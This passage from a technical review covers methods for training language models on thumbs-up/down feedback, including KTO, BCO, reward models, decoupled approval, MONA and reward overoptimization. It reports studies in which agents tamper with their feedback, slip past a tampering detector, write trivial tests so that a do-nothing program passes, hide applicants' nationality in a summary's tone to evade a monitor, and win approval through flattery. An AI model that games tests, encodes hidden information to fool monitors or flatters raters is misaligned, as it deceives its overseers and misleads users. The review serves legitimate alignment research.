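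The loss falls from 0.5 at m = 0 toward 0.4 as the margin grows, so a larger margin is always better. The same holds for any response that more than half of raters approve of. If fewer than half approve, the loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative. For each response considered on its own, KTO's target therefore depends only on whether most raters approve.

| Share of raters who approve | Score at which log loss settles | Margin that KTO's loss favours | KTO's net pull at m = 0, relative to unanimous approval |
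|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | As low as possible | −0.02 × 10 = −0.2 |
| 51% | 0.04 | As high as possible | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.41 | As high as possible | 0.2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | As high as possible | 0.8 |

The last column shows that the size of the majority still affects how fast KTO moves the model. A response that 90% approve of gets four times the pull of one that 60% approve of. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, the more popular response usually gains at the other's expense. The same constraint limits the margin. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 1%, its implied reward cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats.

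Unequal weights move the dividing line from 50% to λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). If a dataset has 8,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, balancing their total weights with λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 4 puts the line at 80%, the average approval rate. Training would then make a response less likely even if 75% of raters liked it.

Even when a reward model accurately predicts that 60% of raters will approve of a response, the policy trained on it can choose that response much more than 60% of the time. Suppose 60% of raters approve of one response and 40% approve of another, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With log-odds as the reward, the best policy chooses the more popular response 69% of the time at β = 1 and 99.97% of the time at β = 0.1. The developer can try both values without refitting the reward model, whereas changing β in KTO means training on the thumbs again.

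A wrong label also has a different effect under each loss. If a user accidentally presses thumbs-up on a response with a very low score, the label pulls the score up at nearly full strength under log loss but has almost no effect under KTO's loss.

Log loss produces accurate probabilities because of this strong pull. If 999 raters reject a response and one approves, the score settles at −6.9, where the single approval pulls as hard as all the rejections together. A wrong label does more harm when it is the only example of its kind, because the network may learn a false pattern from it. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

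Log loss also preserves the influence of correct labels when they are in the minority. If one tenant in ten notices that a reassuring answer about a lease is wrong and gives it a thumbs-down, and the rest approve, the answer scores 2.2 in log-odds instead of the 4.6 it would get with 99% approval. The lower score helps only if a more accurate answer gets more approval.

### Putting the classifier inside the policy

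A classifier for thumbs doesn't need a separate network. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the policy's own probabilities to compute the score:

f(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − δ

where δ is a baseline. In this method, BCO, log loss on the thumbs trains the policy directly, as KTO does, but with the reward model's target. If 60% of raters approve of a response, its score settles at 0.41 when other responses are ignored. At β = 0.1, the policy will have raised its probability 58 times as much as that of a response with 50% approval. The choice between direct training and a reward model is then mainly a choice of where to store the score. A separate reward model can rate new responses and combine easily with other scores, while BCO needs one less network and one less stage.

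Jung and colleagues justify BCO by relating it to DPO. Let a be the implied reward of a good response, multiplied by β, and b that of a bad response to the same prompt. DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(a − b). The log loss for classifying the two responses separately is always larger, because

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(−(a − b)) + e^(−a) + e^b

The logarithm of the left side is the classification loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is DPO's loss. A low classification loss therefore guarantees an even lower DPO loss. But if raters disagree, the classification loss can't get close to zero, so the guarantee is weak.

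The baseline δ tightens the bound. If a = 3 and b = 1, DPO's loss is 0.13, while the classification loss is 1.36 without a baseline and 0.63 with δ = 2. The best δ for a pair is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Thumbs ratings do not come in pairs, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, smoothed over recent batches.

The argument also assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that a chatbot that writes well but codes badly will collect thumbs-up mostly on writing and thumbs-down mostly on code. They correct for this by training a small classifier to predict the thumb from the prompt alone, then weighting each thumbs-down by

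probability of thumbs-up given the prompt / probability of thumbs-down given the prompt

Suppose users rate 1,000 writing responses and 1,000 coding responses, and approve of 80% of the writing and 20% of the code. A thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 4, and one on code gets 0.25. The weighted totals are 800 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down for writing, and 200 of each for code. The topic no longer predicts the label, so the reward model can't use it as a shortcut. But code, where the model most needs to improve, now has only a fifth of the total weight.

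To test this correction, Jung and colleagues trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on data in which one task supplied most of the good responses and another most of the bad ones. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and uncorrected BCO made the model worse at the task that supplied most of the bad responses. Corrected BCO improved the model on that task.

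They also simulated thumbs by treating the top helpfulness score in UltraFeedback as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. BCO with the correction beat BCO without it in all six combinations of two starting models and three datasets. In one of these tests, GPT-4 compared StableLM's answers with GPT-3.5's. StableLM's win rate was 12.2% with plain log loss, 13.8% with the baseline, 14.8% with the correction for prompts and 16.2% with both. Weighting the thumbs-up instead of the thumbs-down gave the best result on one dataset but did worse than no correction on another.

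KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three simulated datasets. But Jung and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues got worse results when they replaced KTO's curve with BCO's logarithmic one, but they kept KTO's reference point and did not correct for differences between prompts. Neither comparison shows which loss is better for real thumbs.

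### Other objectives based on classification and inference

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) presents NCA, another method that classifies one response at a time. NCA trains the policy to tell whether a response came from the best policy or from the reference model, using the implied reward as the log-odds. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' implied rewards, so both responses can become less likely as long as the gap grows. NCA's loss also depends on the absolute level of each reward.

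For a preference pair, NCA's loss raises the likelihood of the preferred response with a weight of 1 and lowers the likelihood of both responses with a weight of ½. The terms for the preferred response alone are minimized at σ(f) = 2/3, which at β = 1 makes that response twice as likely as under the reference model. Chen and colleagues found that NCA kept preferred responses from becoming less likely and did better than DPO in mathematics and coding. But NCA needs several rated responses to each prompt to estimate the right level, so it is not directly suited to a log with one thumb per prompt.

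Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, treat approval as an event and ask which responses the reference model would have given if the rater had approved. By Bayes' rule, the answer is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · probability of approval given x and y

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and raters approve of them 60% and 90% of the time, the target probabilities are 40% and 60%. Using log-odds as the reward at β = 1 gives a much wider gap, 14% and 86%.

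To learn from bad responses as well, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite the probability of approval as one minus the probability of disapproval. Their combined objective maximizes

α · average log π(good responses) − (1 − α) · average log π(bad responses) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where α sets the balance between the two kinds of label. The last term penalizes drift explicitly, which KTO does not. It is also essential for learning from bad responses, because their log-probability can fall without limit. In their experiments, training on bad responses alone worked when β was large enough and could collapse when it was too small, while training on good responses alone worked even with β at zero.

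They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, using a reward model to label two of every four responses good and the other two bad. The version trained on both kinds of label learned fastest, but it was also the quickest to exploit the reward model's errors. Partway through training, its answers began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

### Whether implied rewards generalize worse

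Users rate only a small fraction of responses, so a method must generalize to unrated ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implied rewards with separate reward models that used the same starting models, data and loss. It tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of response pairs that each type ranked correctly.

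| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same dataset, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

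The implied rewards did worse when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on general chat, they even did better at ranking answers in mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to later work.

They argue that the implied reward has difficulty with new wording because it depends on the probability of particular words. If training makes "I agree" more likely, it must take probability away from other words that could have appeared there, including other ways of agreeing. A separate reward model scores its internal representation of the whole text, which can be similar for two sentences with no words in common.

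The effect can be large, as Razin and colleagues found in a simpler experiment. They used a few fixed responses to train both types of reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, and both ranked those responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied rewards got about 2% right. Guessing would give 50%, so training had caused the implied rewards to rank nearly all the reworded responses backwards.

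Other researchers had suggested that implied rewards do worse because the policy must learn to write good answers, which can be harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle: find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implied reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model, although the language model that supplied the implied reward could not write a single correct route.

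These experiments used preference pairs instead of thumbs, but the explanation is about how the model computes the score, not the type of label, so it probably applies to BCO and KTO too. If so, a thumbs-down on one dangerous database command might do little to prevent the same mistake in different words.

Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models on single good-or-bad labels for summaries in one language, then used them to choose among summaries in another. Across 30 combinations of six languages, an automatic judge preferred the chosen summaries to the original model's output 58.8% of the time on average. The reward models had therefore learned something about quality that did not depend on particular words.

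A reward model trained on a different language from the policy's sometimes gave better results than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model overrates certain words in the language it was trained on, and that a policy writing in that language can score higher by using those words more often.

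## What the optimality-label reading predicts for language models

Griffith and colleagues built Advise for games with many steps, but its formula also applies to a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt. Advise multiplies two estimates of the right action, one from the game's own reward and one from the trainer's labels. A language model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels has no game reward, but the reference model can supply the first estimate because it already makes some responses more probable than others.

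### From Advise to the KL-penalized optimum

Let D(y) be the net number of thumbs on response y (thumbs-up minus thumbs-down), and let C be the probability that a thumb is correct. If only one response is right, Advise's feedback policy is proportional to

C^D(y) · (1 − C)^(sum of D over all other responses)

Write S for the sum of D over all responses, including y. The second exponent is then S − D(y), and the expression becomes

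(1 − C)^S · [C / (1 − C)]^D(y)

The factor (1 − C)^S is the same for every response, so it has no effect once the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the rest by the reference model gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(D(y) · ln[C / (1 − C)])

The best policy under the two-stage recipe is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The two are identical if

r(x, y) = D(y) and β = 1 / ln[C / (1 − C)]

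For a single response, reading thumbs as labels therefore leads to the same policy as treating the net count as a reward with a penalty for drift from the reference model. The raters' reliability, C, determines the size of the penalty, β. β is 5.0 when C = 0.55, 0.72 when C = 0.8, and 0.22 when C = 0.99. At C = 0.5 it is infinite, so the policy stays at the reference model. A developer who used the net count as the reward with β = 0.1 would in effect be assuming that only one thumb in 22,000 is wrong.

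Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is ready to show to investors, and the reference model can give three responses. With C = 0.8, each net thumbs-up multiplies a response's weight by 4.

| Response | Reference model | Net thumbs | Weight | Resulting policy | Policy if several responses can be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out two errors in the sales forecast | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
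| Asks who the investors are | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.1 | 3 | 6.4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

If users gave the third response its thumbs-up ratings because it flattered them, the model still chooses it 78% of the time under both readings, because the formula does not distinguish a thumbs-up for a good answer from one for a pleasant answer.

The last column uses Advise's other formula, which allows several responses to be right. It multiplies each reference probability by the response's chance of being right, which is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98 here. This chance can't exceed one, so praise can at most double a response's weight relative to a response without thumbs. That suits questions with many good answers, and here it also limits the shift toward flattery. But if users had given the candid response three net thumbs-down, its share would fall from 47% to under 3%.

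This version is also equivalent to reward training with the logarithm of the chance as the reward and β = 1. Any policy that multiplies the reference model by some positive factor is the best policy when the reward is the logarithm of that factor. In a single turn, a developer who reads thumbs as rewards can therefore always match one who reads them as labels.

Multiplying the two estimates assumes that their errors are independent, which is less plausible for a language model. The reference model's probabilities partly reflect what people commonly write, so a popular myth may start with a high probability. Raters who believe the myth will approve of it, and the formula will count their approval as independent confirmation.

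### Thumbs as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general version of this argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about which responses are desirable and exp(r/β) as new evidence. The best policy is then the posterior, which combines the two, and training is meant to approximate it. They add that without the KL penalty, the policy would collapse onto one response even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

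Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it. The business plan example has the wrong target, so even an algorithm that matched it perfectly would still flatter 78% of the time. The target also doesn't have to come from an exponential. For a chatbot that must never curse, they suggest keeping the reference model's relative probabilities for all clean responses and giving the others zero probability. Advise's formula for several right answers approaches this kind of filter as thumbs accumulate, because each response's chance of being right tends toward one or zero.

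β is a free setting in their account, while in Advise it follows from C. One could try to estimate C from how often raters agree. If two raters are each right with probability C and err independently, they agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects, which would imply that C is 0.80 and 0.83. But annotators who make the same mistake also agree with each other, so this method would take a shared error as a sign of reliability.

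The Bayesian account describes the policy that training would reach if it converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that such limiting results only suggest what happens in practice.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

The two readings can lead to different policies when a conversation has several turns, because a model can then add up its approval across turns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem for preference pairs. Researchers usually assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward collected in each. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people compare them by how far each departs from the best possible decisions. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers found that this assumption fits human choices better.

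If so, a model fitted to the preferences learns the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* and V* are the values of an action and a state if the agent behaves optimally from then on. COACH's advantage compares an action with the current policy, whereas this one compares it with the best action available. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other, which makes it a graded version of the label "right" or "wrong".

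Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward does no harm. Since the best action always earns zero, the most an agent can collect from any state is also zero. The best policy is therefore the same for every discount factor γ, and an agent can behave optimally without looking ahead by taking the action with the highest score in each state.

A learned estimate contains errors, so its highest value in a state may be above or below zero. If the values around a loop add up to more than zero, a model that accumulates them can keep raising its total by repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues compared accumulating the estimate with simply taking the highest-scoring action in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers correctly predicted the better one in 73 of them. They based their predictions on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive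 or negative total and whether the task was meant to end. The preferences were simulated, so the runs test what follows from assuming that people judge this way, not whether they do.

The same problem would be severe for thumbs. A reward model fitted to thumbs won't necessarily score the best response at zero. Suppose the best response in every turn has an 80% chance of a thumbs-up. A language model that maximizes its total thumbs-ups would average 4 in a five-turn conversation and 16 in a twenty-turn one, so it would gain by prolonging the conversation. Subtracting the highest score in each state would remove this incentive, and it removed every difference in performance when Knox and colleagues tried it in 90 gridworlds. But a chatbot has too many possible responses to find the highest score exactly.

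Knox and colleagues also point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT already train on each turn as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ = 0. This makes sense if the scores are optimal advantages, but it is hard to justify if they are rewards, because rewards in a conversation should add up. The label reading would not change the training code, but it gives developers a reason not to extend the same scores to whole conversations.

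### Five predictions

For single responses, the optimality-label reading predicts no change in the best policy, as the derivation above shows. Reinterpreting thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback this way will therefore not reduce flattery in one-turn answers.

The optimality-label reading predicts that a model will resist learning to collect praise over many turns. If a thumbs-up only marks one response as right, the model has no reason to flatter a user early in a conversation to get easier ratings later, or to keep the user talking. This protection requires the developer to train the model on each response using only that response's label, and it disappears if the developer adds the labels up.

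Random rating errors should do little damage. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time and err independently. After 25 ratings, a right response will have a net count of about 15 and a wrong one about −15, typically varying by 4 either way. Treating thumbs as rewards tolerates these errors about as well, since the two responses would have average approvals of 80% and 20%. The difference is that under the label reading, more ratings strengthen the evidence that a response is right or wrong, whereas under the reward reading they only make the estimate of its average approval more precise.

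That growing certainty is harmful when users share an error. Suppose 60% of users approve of a flattering response and 50% approve of a candid one, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With C = 0.8, ten ratings of each response make the flattering one 16 times as likely as the candid one, and a hundred ratings of each make it about a trillion times as likely. A reward model fitted with log loss would settle at log-odds of 0.41 for the flattering response and 0 for the candid one, however many ratings it received. At the same β of 0.72, the flattering response would be only 1.8 times as likely. The label reading therefore does not protect against shared error, and this version of it amplifies the error.

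Finally, repeated rounds of training, like those Williams and colleagues ran with KTO, should expose the model to new rater mistakes each round. A fixed log contains only the mistakes users made about the old policy's responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 to a certain kind of request is manipulative. A log of 1,000 such responses has about a 10% chance of containing a manipulative one. If training on other flattering responses makes the manipulative kind ten times as common, the next log of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The new policy may also have changed its users before they rate its responses, for example by making them trust it. Training each response only on its own label doesn't prevent these problems, because the new ratings become the labels for the next round.

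### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested agents that could interfere with their own feedback. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room collecting apples. Small apples were worth 1 point. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback as a number, so the agent could raise its score by pushing a block.

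The researchers first replaced reward with approval. A simulated supervisor judged how good each action was in the long run, and the agent maximized only its immediate approval, as in TAMER. But the agent could still gain immediately by pushing a block. The researchers then introduced decoupled approval, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the feedback changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

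To see why this helps, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval of it, and c the amount that tampering adds to the number the agent reads. The update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

The action the agent carried out determines c and was chosen independently of k. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The term with c therefore averages to zero, and only true approval affects the expected update. If the agent had asked about the action it carried out, as in ordinary approval training, the update would have reinforced a push that raised the number.

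The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent tampered, meaning the number it read differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at some point. The researchers tried approval with two standard algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, feedback open to tampering | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
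| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward, feedback protected from tampering | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from judging each action separately, which supports the prediction about collecting praise over many turns. Agents trained on immediate approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across one on the way to an apple. Decoupling reduced this remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from touching the blocks.

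Detecting and punishing the behaviour worked much worse. The detector was accurate on an agent trained without it, and missed none of that agent's tampering. When the researchers trained a new agent against the detector, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval performed moderately worse than the agent whose feedback was protected, losing 7% of the return with policy gradients and 20% with Q-learning. These results depend on a supervisor who already knows how good every action is. Uesato and colleagues took the supervisor's judgments from a network trained on the protected version of the task, and the agents needed about 100 million steps of experience. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions whose results they never saw.

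In a chatbot, decoupling could mean sending the user one response and asking for a rating of another. A rater who has not just been flattered by the first response may judge the second more soberly, but the second can still influence them through flattery as they read it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for an action that specifically raises its own approval. Decoupling therefore leaves the shared preference for flattery intact, as the label reading predicts.

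### MONA and the judgment of a plan in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). An overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be later, without seeing what actually happens, and training optimizes each step for that judgment alone. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high score by coordinating several steps in a way its designers don't want.

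In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of Gemini's tests that it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's score, so writing easy tests increased the model's reward. On a list-sorting problem, Gemini learned to write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged.

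MONA used the same scores but trained each step only on its own score. The resulting model scored lower on its own tests and higher on tests the researchers had held back. They ran each method ten times. The setting is somewhat artificial because they told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

In a second experiment, the model summarized loan applications, then decided whether to accept each one after seeing only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, with gloomier wording for English applicants than for Welsh ones. It scored nearly perfectly without alerting the monitor. The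 MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

Both experiments support the prediction that separate labels remove the incentive to set up later rewards. They are also closer to a chatbot than the room of apples is, although each has only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't prevent a single response from flattering its reader, and their analysis shows that the incentive to influence the current judgment remains. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a similar failure in code, where the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

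The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was maximizing only immediate approval. This is indirect evidence for the danger of repeated rounds, where new ratings come from users who have already experienced the effects of earlier responses.

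It also conflicts with *RLHS*, which improved ratings by showing raters the simulated outcomes of advice. Seeing outcomes can help raters recognize that a pleasant answer was wrong, but it can also lead them to reward a hidden strategy that produced an outcome they like. Farquhar and colleagues prefer judgments made in advance, combined with other methods for catching deception within a single step. For a question about a lease, where the danger is one misleading answer, seeing the outcome seems more useful. The argument for judging in advance is stronger for an agent that can take many steps before anyone checks its work.

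### What the protection costs

MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximize the total. This helps if the measure is faulty, but otherwise it is a loss. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

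The size of the loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true long-term value of each action, MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the value of taking the action and then continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Users who rate responses may not look that far ahead. If they don't, training on separate labels would make useful clarifying questions rarer.

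Farquhar and colleagues varied the overseer's accuracy in a third environment, Camera Dropbox, where an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent often needed to plan several steps ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons still gave good performance without reward hacking. This result partly supports the prediction about random error, but longer horizons also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

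*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. In the original project's data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval led to no reward hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward but completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

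Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. More training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back. An agent that usually fails at its task has few opportunities to exploit it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

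## Overoptimization in controlled tests and in Meta's chatbots

A model may do well on a single test at the end of training only because training stopped before overoptimization began. Researchers therefore track two scores throughout training. The proxy score is the one that training optimizes, such as a reward model's output. The gold score comes from a more trustworthy judge that plays no part in the training. Overoptimization has begun when the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score starts to fall. Researchers usually plot both scores against the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model.

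### Reward models and a judge that never errs

The standard design dates from 2022, when Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of human ratings, which would have cost too much for so many measurements. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the comparisons, and kept the rest for testing. They then either trained a language model against each proxy or sampled n responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest.

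With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the curves:

best of n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here *a* sets how fast the score rises at first, and *b* sets how soon the gains run out. In reinforcement learning, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of about 7 nats, and is back to zero at about 55 nats. If *b* is 0.4 instead, the score peaks at 1.79, at about 20 nats. The same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped by lowering *b*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

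The gold judge always marked the response it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no errors (in Griffith and colleagues' terms, the consistency C was 1). Overoptimization still occurred because the proxies had learned from a limited set of responses and misjudged others that training later produced, a problem that even perfectly reliable thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not prevent.

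Random noise has a milder effect. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in true quality is then a fixed share of the gain in the proxy score:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of simple noise can't explain the decline. This agrees with the label reading, under which random rating errors should do little damage.

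Using four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but making four passes through the same comparisons gave no better score than a single pass. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty for drift. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so a developer could have got the same result by stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

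The researchers also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. Comparing two training methods at the same divergence can be misleading, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can greatly affect quality. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

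### Direct objectives, including KTO

DPO and KTO have no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy's implied reward can fail in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports tests of DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used the models' win rate in place of the gold score.

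The win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. When the constraint on drift was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's hardly fell when it was trained with IPO. With DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to detect the decline.

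The proposed explanation is that the preference data don't fully determine which policy training should produce. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that always gives the third response and one that splits evenly between the first two. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to responses that no rater has seen.

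KTO has the same weakness when raters disagree evenly. If the first two responses each get one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, with equal weights and a fixed reference point, the two losses for each response add up to 1 however likely the response is, so KTO does nothing to keep either response likely. BCO's log loss, with a fixed baseline, is lowest at one score for each response, which limits how far the response's probability can fall. When raters agree, KTO is safer than DPO in this respect because it raises the probability of the praised response itself, not just the gap between two responses.

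*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested KTO in a toy problem built around a single preference pair. DPO and IPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data, but KTO showed no sign of overoptimization.

With a real language model, KTO did overoptimize. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data at several values of β. GPT-4 then scored its responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. As the divergence grew, the average score eventually fell under KTO, DPO and IPO alike. KTO's flattening curve limits each example's influence but does not prevent overoptimization. The labels came from preference pairs, so this experiment does not show how KTO behaves on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

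Gorbatovski and colleagues reduced the decline by updating the reference model during training, either by blending the current policy into it at every step, with a weight of 60%, or by replacing it with the current policy every 512 steps. At the same divergence from the original model, all three methods produced better responses with these updates. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, periodic replacement raised KTO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, from 33.1% to 41.3%.

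For KTO, replacing the reference model resets every implied reward to zero, so each label again has its full effect on training. That would help good responses whose probability had fallen too far for KTO to recover them, but it would also restore the effect of wrong labels. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that such updates can cause unnecessary drift because they ignore whether each example needs them. They instead adjusted β separately for each preference pair and found a better trade-off between quality and divergence. They measured this trade-off only for versions of DPO, and compared their method with KTO only on general chatbot benchmarks.

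Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose another remedy in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They used a gold reward model to label summaries and judge the results. With a weak constraint on drift, DPO reached its best win rate after training on only 30–40% of the data. Their method weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write both responses, relative to the reference model, and caps the weight. As the policy moves away from the data, the weights shrink and training almost stops by itself, at a divergence of about 30 nats.

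Automated evaluations can give conflicting results about whether a remedy works. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalizes long responses. The penalized version had a higher win rate when a trained reward model judged the responses (83.9% against 81.8%) but a lower one when GPT-4 did (58.0% against 71.1%). GPT-4 may have favored longer responses, or the reward model may have missed a loss of useful detail.

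### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a test that trains KTO and a binary reward model on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and tracks a gold score for both. Jung and colleagues compared KTO with BCO on simulated thumbs but reported only the final win rates. A better test would give both methods the same log of single labels and the same starting model, then track quality throughout training. It should compare the best quality each method reaches, since equal divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization.

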